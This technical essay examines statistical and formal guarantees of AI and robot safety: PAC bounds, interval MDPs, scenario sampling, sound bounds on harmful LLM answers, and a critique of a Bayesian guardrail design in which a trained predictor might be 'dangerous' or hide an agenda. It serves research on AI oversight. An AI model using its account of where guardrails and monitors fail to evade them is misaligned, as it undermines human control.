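Some of the doubt about a model is statistical, since another week of tests would have given the engineer with the theorem a slightly different failure rate. A proof can allow for this kind of doubt, but doing so changes the form of its conclusion.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if someone managed to build it.

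| Level | World model | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code | A controller trained on recorded trips |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to models they wrote themselves | A system that proposes causes of sensor failure and gives the dust theory a reasonable probability |
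| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps learned, with a full audit by human experts | The engineer's two theories, after sensor specialists have checked them |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound simplification of physical laws | A model of the sensors derived from optics |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | A proof that the controller never orders a speed above 1 metre per second, whatever the sensors report |

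Learned models mostly fall at levels 1 to 3. Dalrymple and colleagues place a Bayesian posterior over theories at level 2, or at level 4 if it passes additional checks. If a language model writes the world model as a readable program, they place the program at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. One system can combine levels, using a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

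The scale measures how well people can inspect and check a model, regardless of how much data the model is based on. Specialists could audit the robot's model and agree with every part of it even though its failure rate comes from only 100 test steps.

### Adding a confidence level

If the model is known, we can prove that the probability of harm is at most ε. If the model is learned from data, we can prove this limit only with confidence 1 − δ over the data. ε accounts for what the sensors might do on the route, and δ accounts for the possibility that the tests were unusually lucky. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. As before, the confidence level applies to the procedure that produces the limit, not to this particular limit.

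Suppose the engineer makes no assumption about why the sensors fail, except that they fail together with the same probability *r* in every step, independently of earlier steps. She then sees 1,000 clean steps. Her 95% limit is the value of *r* at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *r*)^1000 = 0.05

This gives *r* = 0.3%, the same limit as the Rule of Three. The risk over the next 100 steps is then at most 1 − (1 − *r*)^100, which is 25.9% when *r* is not rounded.

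To certify a joint failure rate of 0.0001 per step, the rate in the theorem, with 95% confidence, she would need 29,956 clean steps. A rate of one in a billion would take about 3 billion. Raising the confidence adds far fewer steps than lowering the rate. At 99.9% confidence, the 0.0001 rate would take about 69,000 steps.

She also has to choose the length of the test in advance. If she restarts the count after every joint failure, she will eventually get 29,956 clean steps in a row, however dangerous the robot is. The method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoids this problem but needs a longer test.

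### How much data an assumption replaces

The engineer needs far less data if she assumes that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that each sensor failed 10 times in the 1,000 steps, but the two never failed in the same step. Each sensor's failure rate is then at most 1.83% with 97.5% confidence, so both limits hold with at least 95% confidence. Because she assumes independence, she can multiply the two limits, which gives a limit of 0.034% per step on the rate at which both sensors fail together and 3.3% on the risk for the route. If she also assumes that the sensors have the same failure rate, she can pool their records into 20 failures in 2,000 readings, which lowers the limit on the route's risk to 2.1%.

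Assuming that the sensors fail independently reduces the number of steps needed even more when the sensors are better. Two sensors that each fail in 0.5% of steps would have about 6 failures between them in 600 steps. That record is enough to bound each sensor's failure rate at 1% and, if they fail independently, their joint failure rate at 0.01%. Without assuming independence, the same joint bound takes 50 times as many steps.

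However, the confidence level doesn't account for the chance that the assumption is false. If a shared fault disables both sensors in 0.1% of steps, the robot still has a 55% chance of completing 600 steps without a joint failure. The engineer could then certify a joint failure rate of 0.0001 with 95% confidence when the true rate is about ten times higher.

### Interval Markov decision processes

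An interval Markov decision process is an MDP in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one. To build one from data, the engineer follows four steps:

1. She records the robot's transitions and counts how often each action in each state led to each next state.
2. She turns each count into a confidence interval for the transition's true probability.
3. She divides δ among the intervals. With *m* unknown probabilities, each interval may be wrong with probability δ/*m*, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ.
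4. She solves the model as before, but assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives the standard result that the true MDP lies within the learned intervals with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the true risk can't exceed the worst-case risk within those intervals. The reasoning is the same as for the worker who could dim the lights, except that the imaginary opponent now chooses probabilities.

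The intervals have to be narrow because, as the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) warns, small errors in the probabilities can accumulate along a path. The choice of formula in the second step affects how narrow they are. Hoeffding's inequality, which many researchers use because it is simple and general, would give an upper limit of about 4% per step on the robot's joint failure rate after 1,000 clean steps. This allows a risk of up to 98% over 100 steps, whereas the exact binomial calculation gave a limit of 25.9% from the same record.

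The third step can raise the limit just as much. Suppose the engineer suspects that dust gathers in certain places, so she gives each of the 100 steps on the route its own unknown failure rate. After 300 clean routes, she has seen each step only 300 times, and each of her 100 intervals must be correct with 99.95% confidence, so her limit on the route's risk is 92%. If she treats all the steps as alike, the same 30,000 clean steps give a limit of 1%.

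She could also get 1% by ignoring the steps and counting 300 harmless routes, which requires no assumption about where dust gathers. An interval model is therefore a poor choice for a single fixed route. It becomes useful when the robot might take a new route or follow a new strategy, because it can use data from steps the robot has tried to set limits for journeys it hasn't.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, reduce this cost by using what engineers already know about how the probabilities are related. In their example, a controller sends commands to a Mars rover over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives depends on the rover's position in a known way, but also on the unknown reliability of each channel:

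P(command arrives) = *v*₁*θ*₁ + *v*₂*θ*₂

The weights *v*₁ and *v*₂ are known for each position, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the two reliabilities. An interval for one position therefore limits which pairs of reliabilities are possible. This narrows the intervals for every other position, including those the rover has never visited.

They tested this on simulated data, with 100,000 runs per model and a confidence of 99.9%. In a rover model with about 192,000 states, separate intervals could show only that the best strategy's chance of success lay between 0% and 79.7%. Using the shared parameters narrowed this range to 48.8–51.5%. In an aircraft model, the range shrank from 67–81.4% to 72.5–76.1%. Computing the exact worst case is intractable in general, so these ranges come from simplifications that can loosen a limit but never invalidate it.

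The method can also reveal a false assumption. If the assumed structure is correct, the probability that no parameter values fit all the intervals at once is at most δ, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat such a conflict as evidence against the structure. For example, if a shared fault disables both sensors in 1% of steps, a typical 1,000-step test would include 10 joint failures and about 20 failures of each sensor. Independent sensors that each failed in 2% of steps would fail together in only about 0.04% of steps, far too rarely to explain 10 joint failures. But a fault that does not occur during the test leaves the intervals consistent.

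An interval model needs a finite set of states, but *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) extends the approach to systems that move continuously by dividing the space into regions and counting how many sampled moves end in each. If the system's parameters are uncertain, a move may end anywhere in a small area instead of at a single point. The lower limit on a region's probability then includes only the areas that lie wholly inside the region, and the upper limit includes every area that touches it.

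All of these intervals assume that the probabilities stay the same between test and deployment, and that the recorded state includes everything that affects the next step. Dust could break both assumptions. If it is present on some days but not others and nobody records it, 1,000 clean steps from one morning are little more than a single observation of a clean day.

### The scenario approach

One way to deal with changing conditions is to treat them as a random sample. Suppose the manager's company has thousands of warehouses, some much dustier than others. The engineer picks *N* of them at random and works out the robot's risk in each. The scenario approach then gives an upper limit on the share of all warehouses that are riskier than the worst one she examined.

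To see why this is possible, consider the riskiest 2% of warehouses. Each warehouse she picks has a 98% chance of being outside this group, so her whole sample of *N* misses it with probability 0.98^*N*. If the sample includes at least one warehouse from the group, at most 2% of warehouses can be worse than the worst she saw. In general, the share of worse warehouses is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*, the same formula as for clean steps. With 300 sampled warehouses and 99% confidence, ε is 1.5%.

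The number of warehouses the engineer needs to sample doesn't depend on how complicated each one is. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) found that a few thousand samples were enough for tight limits, regardless of the number of states or random parameters. But they assumed that the engineer knows the exact probabilities in every environment she samples.

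Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, remove that assumption. They build an interval model of each sampled environment, which gives a limit with its own confidence level. Their theorem allows for a few of these limits being wrong, and the result is a single guarantee that covers both the uncertainty from sampling environments and the uncertainty in each model.

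In one of their experiments, a simulated drone has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle in varying wind. They used 300 sets of conditions to train the controller and another 300 to test it. The lowest guaranteed chance of success among the test conditions was 71%. With 99% confidence, the drone's chance of success would fall below 71% in at most 2.7% of new sets of conditions. When they tried 1,000 new sets, it fell below 71% in 0.3% of them. Discarding the worst few test results gives a higher guaranteed chance of success but allows more exceptions. When they discarded the 10 worst, the limit on exceptions rose to 7.5%, and the observed share was 5.7%.

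The guarantee doesn't limit how risky the exceptions can be. Suppose the highest limit on the risk of harm among the engineer's 300 warehouses was 4%, and at most 2.7% of warehouses are riskier than that. The robot might cause harm on every trip in those riskier warehouses, so its average risk across the company could be as high as 6.6%.

The sample also has to come from the same distribution as the places where the robot will work. If the engineer tests only warehouses whose managers volunteer, and managers of dusty warehouses volunteer less often, her confidence level no longer applies.

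### Bayesian verification of unknown parameters

A Bayesian can use the same kind of model without intervals by working out which parameter values meet the specification and then adding up the posterior probability of those values. The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) mentions related work by Bortolussi and Silvetti, who used Bayesian reasoning to find parameter values for which a continuous-time Markov chain meets a specification.

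The robot meets the specification "H has probability at most 1%" if *r* is at most about 0.01%. With a uniform prior and 1,000 clean steps, the posterior probability that *r* is that low is 1 − (1 − *r*)^1001, evaluated at that threshold, or 9.6%. Given the prior and the data, this particular robot therefore has a 9.6% probability of meeting the specification.

This is stricter than asking for an average risk of 1%. After 9,900 clean steps, the engineer's average risk is 1%, but the probability that the robot meets the specification is only 63%. The table shows how many clean steps she needs for different claims about the 100-step route.

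| Claim | Clean steps needed |
|---|---|
| The average risk is 1%, with a uniform prior | 9,900 |
| The risk is at most 1% with 95% posterior probability, with the Jeffreys prior | 19,100 |
| The risk is at most 1% with 95% posterior probability, with a uniform prior | 29,800 |
| The risk is at most 1% with 95% confidence, for a test of fixed length | 29,800 |
| The risk is at most 1% with 95% confidence, whenever she stops | 148,000 |

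The two figures of 29,800 differ by one step before rounding. Only the Bayesian figure depends on a prior, and only that figure concerns a probability for this particular robot.

Assumptions also reduce the amount of data needed when a model has several parameters. If the engineer assumes that the sensors are independent and equally reliable, the 20 failures in 2,000 readings give a 44% probability that the robot meets the specification, compared with 9.6% without those assumptions. Both figures depend on the failure rates being constant and on some set of parameter values describing the real robot.

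### Bayesian neural networks as world models

For most parts of a warehouse, engineers have no formula whose parameters they could estimate. A neural network can learn from recorded trips how the robot moves, but an ordinary network has a single value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian neural network instead has a posterior over the weights, so each setting of the weights acts as a theory of how the robot moves.

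A supermartingale certificate can cover many of these theories at once. The engineer chooses a set of weight settings with a total posterior probability of at least 1 − δ and looks for a function *V* that meets the three conditions for every setting in the set. If she finds one, the risk from the starting state *s* is at most *V*(*s*), with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. The posterior predictive probability of harm is then at most *V*(*s*) + δ, even if harm is certain under every other setting.

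The robot's joint failure rate can stand in for the weights. After 1,000 steps without a failure, and with a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the rate is at most 0.3% is 95%. The function *V* = 0.003 × *k*, where *k* is the number of steps left, is a valid certificate for every rate in that range and gives a limit of 30% at the start. Adding the 5% probability that the rate is higher gives a limit of 35% on the posterior predictive probability. The exact value is 9.1%, so using one certificate for the whole range gives quite a loose limit.

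For a real network, checking the certificate is also much harder. The checker has to cover every state in a cell together with every setting of the weights in the set. It can't divide the weights into small ranges as it does with positions, because splitting each of 1,000 weights into even two ranges would produce 2^1000 combinations. It has to use cruder limits on the network's output, and these become looser with each predicted step.

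The engineer must also decide whether the weights stay the same for the whole route. They should if they represent a fixed but unknown fact about the warehouse. Drawing new weights from the posterior at every step often makes the calculation easier, but it gives different answers. For the engineer with two theories, who gives the shared fault a probability of 13%, drawing a theory afresh at each step raises the calculated risk over 100 steps from 9% to 13%.

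The shortcut is too pessimistic in that case, but it can also be too optimistic. Suppose harm required joint failures in two particular consecutive steps. Drawing a new theory at each step gives a probability of 2 in a million. The correct figure is 13 in a million, because a first joint failure makes it much more likely that the fault is real and that a second joint failure will follow. A certificate that allows the weights to change at each step only in this random way can therefore understate the risk from persistent faults.

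The posterior over the weights is also an approximation in practice, which adds an error that none of these calculations include.

### Measuring the error of a learned model

Another option is to learn a single model and measure how wrong it is. If the learned model's probabilities for the next state are never wrong by more than *e* for any event, its probability of harm within *n* steps is wrong by at most *n* × *e*. This works like the earlier correction for a wrong model, except that *e* comes from measurement rather than someone's judgement.

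*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn world models with such error estimates built in. The agent would learn a simplified model of its surroundings, and a verifier would check the agent's strategy in that model while tracking how far the model could be from reality. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, although it builds on earlier work that measured the error of learned models.

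Existing estimates of the error tend to be too cautious, and they usually assume the agent keeps visiting the same states in the same proportions or has already explored everything. Delgrange illustrates the danger with a warehouse agent that was trained mainly in one corridor and discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe, but the agent has never encountered the forklifts that drive there.

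An average error can hide this problem. If the shortcut made up 0.1% of the training steps, the model could be completely wrong about it and still have an average error of only 0.1%. Planning makes the problem worse, because a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that this search can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. They conclude that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a system is safe.

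Delgrange proposes to keep updating the error estimate for each part of the environment, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until the agent has enough data about it. Another idea is to keep a set of all the models that fit the data and accept a new strategy only if it is an improvement under every model. Existing methods of this kind have guarantees, but they need a lot of data and don't scale to large environments.

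If the agent meets something entirely new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a new world model as a program, and a model checker would test strategies in it. This check can show that a strategy is safe in the program, but not that the program matches the warehouse, so a strategy could pass even if the program leaves out the forklifts.

### Bounds on harmful text

For a language model, part of the problem disappears because the random process is itself a computer program. At each step, the program calculates an exact probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so nobody has to estimate these probabilities from data.

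Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use this to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The tree is too large to search completely, but the sum of the probabilities of the harmful answers found is a proved lower bound on the total. To find such answers quickly, the search follows patterns in the model's internal activity that usually accompany harmful text. If these patterns are misleading, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the bound is still valid.

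Only the lower bound is proved in this way. The upper bound comes from sampling answers and has a confidence level, like the engineer's limit from clean steps. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small language model, for the ingredients of an explosive. At one setting, random sampling produced no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5.2% with 95% confidence. The search processed the same number of tokens and proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 1 in 2.4 million.

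The true probability could be anywhere in that wide range. A safety case depends on the upper limit, and lowering it to one in a million by sampling would take about 3.7 million answers with none harmful. The lower bound can show that a model is not perfectly safe, but not that harm is rare. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also computes sound bounds without sampling, in its case on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt satisfies a safety property.

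Nazeri and colleagues bound the probability of a harmful answer from one fixed language model, given one prompt, a maximum answer length and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its tokens. With one model and prompt, they saw no harmful answers at a low randomness setting and four at a higher one. The probability also depends on how harm is defined. In the explosives test, any answer that named one of three listed chemicals counted as harmful.

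The bound therefore doesn't cover rewordings of the question or what a reader does with the answer, which would require a model of people. Nazeri and colleagues hope to extend their method from single prompts to distributions over prompts. If a developer estimates such a distribution from past conversations, the bound will again depend on data, and on future users asking the same kinds of questions.

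## What does a posterior still guarantee when a neural network approximates it?

Scientist AI's guardrail would use the neural network Q in place of the exact posterior P_n. If the risk of harm is 9% under P_n but Q outputs 0.5%, the guardrail lets the robot go out, however good the prior and the data were.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Bayes' rule divides by P(data), which is a sum over all the theories. The engineer can avoid computing this sum by simulation. She draws a theory from her prior, simulates the test under it, and keeps the theory if the simulated record matches the real one. The theories she keeps appear roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. This works well for a record of 50 clean steps, which about 92% of simulations reproduce. But suppose the real record lists exactly when each sensor failed during 1,000 steps, with 10 failures each. Even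 if the sensors fail independently, a simulation reproduces that list with a probability of only about 2 × 10^−49. The engineer could compare only the number of failures of each kind, which is all she needs, but a dataset of scientific measurements and human writing has no such short summary.

Practitioners therefore use more sophisticated samplers, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, as Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) explain in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves at random from theory to theory so that, in the long run, it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. It scales better, but in general nobody can say how far off the answer still is when the computer stops.

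### Amortised inference

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, describe a form of amortised inference in which a network learns in advance to spot mismatched pairs of theories and records. For the robot, it has three steps:

1. The engineer draws a theory from the prior and simulates a test record under it.
2. In half of the cases, she replaces the theory with a fresh draw from the prior, so that it has nothing to do with the record.
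3. She trains the network to output *d*, the probability that a theory and a record belong together.

For the best possible network, *d*/(1 − *d*) equals the theory's posterior divided by its prior. The shared-fault theory has a prior of 20% and, after 50 clean steps, a posterior of 13%. The ratio is 0.66, so the network should output 0.40. If it outputs 0.30 instead, the engineer gets a posterior of 8.6% and a harm estimate of 6.4% instead of 9.2%, and she can't tell from the output that they are wrong.

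Bengio and colleagues (2026) require Q's training objective, *J*, to be zero if Q agrees with P_n on every query and positive otherwise. A second trained model, the Explainer, would help with hard questions. If someone asks whether the robot will cause harm, the Explainer might propose the statement "dust can disable both sensors at once". Q then estimates the probability that the statement is true (say, 13%) and the probability of harm if it is true (64%) or false (1%). Weighting the two harm estimates by how likely each case is gives a 9% probability of harm. If the Explainer never proposes dust, the answer depends on whether Q's direct estimate happens to account for it.

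An exact posterior is always consistent, but Q's estimates can contradict each other. For example, a direct query to Q might return a risk of 4% even though its own three estimates imply 9%. Bengio and colleagues accept that Q will never be perfectly consistent. Developers can find such contradictions without knowing P_n, but a consistent network can still be wrong.

### What holds in the limit

Bengio and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that training brings Q close to P_n (Assumption 4.13). Let Q_t be the network after *t* training steps. They assume that, as training continues, Q_t comes within some margin δ_t of P_n on almost all the queries it will receive in use, and that δ_t shrinks to zero.

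From this they derive a property they call epistemic caution, which means that Q is rarely almost certain when P_n is not. They count a query as a failure at level ρ in two cases:

- Q is above 1 − ρ/2, but P_n is below 1 − ρ.
- Q is below ρ/2, but P_n is above ρ.

With ρ = 2%, a harm estimate below 1% is a failure if P_n is above 2%. By Proposition 4.14, the share of failures goes to zero for any fixed ρ. The proof uses the gap between Q and P_n, which is more than ρ/2 in every failure. Once δ_t is smaller than ρ/2, every failure is therefore a query on which the gap is more than δ_t, and by assumption the share of such queries goes to zero.

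For rare disasters, ρ has to be tiny. To catch estimates below 1 in 2 million when P_n is above 1 in a million, the manager needs a δ_t below 1 in 2 million. The guardrail also compares log-odds, whereas the assumption is about plain differences in probability. Suppose P_n gives a risk of 0.0001% if the system withholds an answer and 0.1% if it releases the answer. With a threshold of 1, a guardrail using P_n would withhold the answer because the risk rises a thousandfold. Q could give 0.0001% in both cases, and a guardrail using Q would then release the answer, even though Q was wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

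Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin for decisions that depend on a threshold (Claim 4.18). If Q is usually within 2 percentage points of P_n, a manager who tolerates a 10% risk should accept only estimates below 8%. If she tolerates 1%, no estimate is low enough. The margin can also fail more often for approved routes than for proposed ones. Suppose Q differs from P_n by more than the margin on 10 of 1,000 proposed routes, and the guardrail approves only 50 routes. If all 10 are among those 50, the margin fails for 20% of approved routes, though it fails for only 1% of proposed routes. The manager also doesn't know how large the margin should be, because Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this kind of error to future work.

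They also acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, Q may still be overconfident on some queries. Even if Q is wrong about only 1 route in 10,000, those routes could all be in dusty warehouses. The share of errors may also change, since an agent that chooses its own actions may seek out the ones Q gets wrong.

### The probability of training a dangerous predictor

If Q converges to P_n, and the guardrail would be safe with P_n itself, then the guardrail with Q becomes safe in the limit. But every real training run stops short of the limit, and the remaining errors might hide a serious danger. Theorem 5.26 of Bengio and colleagues is meant to bound the probability of this.

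They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a threshold, A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. They then sort all possible predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same value of *J*, and define two factors:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks have random weights.
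- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

The theorem states that at every training step:

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so after training it is at most C_bad × R_shell. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 100, training would produce a dangerous predictor with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

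Those two values are invented, because nobody has measured either factor. Bengio and colleagues write that neither can be computed directly in practice. The theorem assumes only that C_bad is finite, so the product could be greater than 1, in which case it would set no limit. Developers could search a loss band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. The search would also be hard, because a network with random weights will almost never predict as well as a trained one. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) describes the chance of a dangerous predictor as "extremely small" under the stated conditions. It adds that the case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them, but reports no results.

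The probability in the theorem is over training runs, which differ in their initial weights and the order of their data. Like a confidence level, it describes a procedure, in this case training. A manager who has bought one trained predictor has either a dangerous one or a safe one, and she can't learn from the theorem how likely harm is on any route. The bound also applies to each training step separately, so if a company released 20 successive versions from one run, the probability that at least one was dangerous could be up to 20 times the bound.

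In the theorem, whether a predictor counts as dangerous depends on P_n, not on the true probabilities. Suppose the shared fault is real, so the robot's true risk is 64%. After 50 clean steps, the engineer's posterior still gives a risk of 9%, and the theorem's test for a dangerous predictor would use the 9%. The bound is also useful only if P_n itself is safe behind the guardrail. Otherwise, most predictors close to P_n would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell would be close to 1.

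### Why the two factors might be small

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users for the chatbot to severely harm them all. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

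But this number is unreliable unless the errors are independent. As with the 0.01 × 0.01 for the robot's sensors, a common cause can make the multiplication invalid. If 1 in 1,000 predictors can't recognise gradual manipulation, those predictors may make all 10,000 errors together, in which case R_shell is at least about 1 in 1,000.

The argument also fails for harm that needs only one mistake. A single wrong approval is enough to send out a dangerous robot, so with the same 1% error rate, R_shell would be about 1%, not 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that require many errors or very large errors.

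An appendix to their paper makes the rarity argument more precise by treating a predictor's errors as an arrow with many coordinates. In the simplest case, all the arrows in a band have the same length and point in random directions. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates and only 100 of them matter for H. Those 100 account for 1% of the arrow's squared length on average. The appendix's formula implies that the probability of their accounting for at least 2% is below about 3 in a billion. However, the errors of real networks may not point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect *J*. They therefore require training to include a minimum share of questions about harm, so that ignoring those questions has more than a negligible effect on *J*.

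Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after it answers, and so doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if they share some feature that makes a network more likely to result from training. To test for this, they suggest checking whether features such as the size of the training updates can distinguish stand-ins for dangerous predictors from other networks with similar losses.

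### Tests of approximate posteriors

The best evidence on how closely trained networks approximate posteriors comes from simulation-based inference, in which scientists use simulations to infer unknown quantities such as the infection rate in an epidemic. They can test a method by choosing the true values, simulating data from them, and using the method to compute a region that contains the true values with, say, 95% probability. Over many repetitions, about 95% of the regions should contain the true values. If fewer do, the method is overconfident.

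Hermans and colleagues ran this test on seven problems, including an epidemic, a queue and the gravitational waves from colliding black holes. They gave each method between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations to learn from. They tested the amortised networks on at least 5,000 new datasets, and the other methods on 300, because those have to approximate the posterior from scratch for each dataset.

Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was generally worse with fewer simulations and with methods that approximate one posterior at a time. Some of these methods use their early estimates to decide what to simulate next, so if those estimates rule out the true values, the methods may never simulate the cases that would correct the error. More simulations did not always help. Averaging five networks trained on the same data consistently reduced overconfidence but did not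 eliminate it.

These tests were favourable to the networks, which had to infer at most three unknown quantities. The simulator was correct by design, so the errors came from the approximation alone. Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse results with more unknowns. Their tests are several years old and don't cover some newer methods, but *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) still treats perfect approximation as unattainable and argues that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic aim. For a guardrail, the equivalent would be to prefer overestimates of harm to underestimates. Requiring *J* to be lowest at P_n does not ensure this, because *J* could penalise both errors equally.

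Developers would struggle to run the same test on Q. The amortised networks in these experiments accept any dataset, so researchers can test them on thousands of invented ones. Q learns the posterior for only one dataset, D_n, so a comparable test would mean training new predictors on hundreds of invented datasets. Even for their small problems, Hermans and colleagues needed around 200 days of processor time to evaluate an amortised method and 2,800 for one that has to be retrained for each dataset. Developers can instead compare Q's forecasts with real events, but if Q scores poorly, they won't know whether Q approximates P_n badly or P_n itself forecasts badly.

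We would learn less about Q from calibration tests on current language models, because those models are trained to predict text and Bengio and colleagues don't plan to build Q from one. They suggest that retraining a language model with their objective could provide early evidence, but they report no such experiment.

### Proving limits on a posterior

Once the prior, the data and the theories are fixed, P_n is a definite number, even if nobody can calculate it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a claim such as "P_n is below 10%" is therefore mathematically true or false, even when it concerns something unobservable, such as a person's intentions. So someone might prove the claim without calculating P_n exactly or trusting a network.

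*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) does this for probabilistic programs, which describe a Bayesian model as a series of random draws and observations. The method runs such a program on ranges of values instead of single draws. The engineer could use this idea for her uniform prior and 1,000 clean steps. She divides the possible joint failure rates, from 0 to 1, into 10,000 equal cells. Within each cell, the likelihood is highest at the lower end and the risk on the next route is highest at the upper end. She can take the extremes in every cell and add up the results to prove that her posterior predictive probability of harm is between 7.9% and 10.4%. With 100,000 cells, the range narrows to 9.0–9.2%, and the exact answer is 9.1%.

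The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so ten unknowns with 10,000 cells each would need 10^40 cells. Beutner and colleagues say their tool, GuBPI, generally struggles with models that have many unknowns, and think it is most useful for testing other inference software. In one of their examples, a lost pedestrian walks back and forth at random until he finds his home, and his step counter shows 1.1 km. Two standard algorithms gave clearly different answers about where he started, and GuBPI's limits proved that one of the answers was wrong. Zaiser and colleagues later reported that the cause was an undocumented assumption that every run of the program makes the same number of random draws.

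Later tools handle other kinds of program:

| Tool | What it can bound | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| GuBPI (Beutner and colleagues) | Posterior probabilities in programs with continuous values and recursion | Few unknowns |
| Diabolo (Zaiser and colleagues) | Posterior probabilities, and often averages, in programs with loops | Whole numbers only; its more informative method does not scale to very large programs |
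| TPInfer (Wang and colleagues) | The posterior probability that something always, or never, happens during a run | A prototype; no nondeterminism |

Diabolo's simpler method follows a loop for a fixed number of rounds and treats the remaining probability as a margin of error. For example, suppose someone throws a die until it shows a 6, we learn that every throw was even, and we want the probability that there was only one throw. The probability of throwing ten even numbers in a row without a 6 is 1 in 59,049, so following the loop for ten rounds is enough to prove that the answer is between 66.66% and 66.67%.

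Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming*, come closest to what a guardrail needs. They bound the probability of a sequence of events given observations, which may also be spread over time. An engineer could use this to bound the probability that the robot's sensors never fail together, given what the robot has observed. The method applies certificates, similar to the supermartingales that prove limits on harm in a known model, to both the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. But every choice in the program must have a probability, so the model can't include a worker whose decisions to dim the lights have no assigned probability.

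People can also write such proofs themselves. *Bayesian Separation Logic* (2025) presents a system of rules for writing them and uses it to verify five statistical programs. One is the textbook burglar alarm example. Another sorts data into clusters, and its posterior is too hard to compute exactly.

None of these methods comes close to handling a posterior over every causal model that a computer could run, but they could still catch some of Q's errors. If developers gave Q the robot's 1,000 clean steps and the uniform prior, and it estimated the risk at 4%, the proved lower limit of 7.9% would show that the estimate was wrong. An estimate of 9% would pass this check, but that would be little evidence that Q is accurate on questions too large for a proof.

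## What happens to both numbers when the true world is outside the model class?

Suppose neither engineer has the right model of the warehouse. Each sensor fails in 1% of steps, as the theorem about the robot assumes, but half of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both sensors at once. The sensors then fail together in about 0.5% of steps, 50 times as often as independent sensors would, and the probability of harm over 100 steps is about 40%.

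The theorem still gives a limit of 1%, because it assumes that the sensors fail independently. A Bayesian can arrive at the same figure. Suppose a third engineer doesn't know how often each sensor fails, so she gives each failure rate a uniform prior, but all her theories treat the failures as independent. In 10,000 test steps, each sensor fails 100 times. She concludes that each rate is about 1% and that the risk on a 100-step route is also about 1%. Her model is misspecified, meaning that none of the theories she considers is true, and more tests only make her surer of the wrong figure.

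### Why more data doesn't help

Her test record would look roughly like this:

| In 10,000 steps | Her record | What independent sensors would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors fail | 50 | 1 |
| Exactly one sensor fails | 100 | 198 |
| Neither sensor fails | 9,850 | 9,801 |

Anyone who compared the two columns would stop believing in independence, but Bayes' rule doesn't make that comparison. If the sensors fail independently at rates *a* and *b*, the likelihood of the record is:

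*a*^100 × (1 − *a*)^9,900 × *b*^100 × (1 − *b*)^9,900

The number of joint failures doesn't appear in this formula. Her posterior would be exactly the same if the sensors had never failed together.

Using the most cautious plausible theory wouldn't help her either. Independent sensors would cause harm with a probability of 40% only if each failed in about 7% of steps, and 100 failures in 10,000 steps make that rate extremely improbable.

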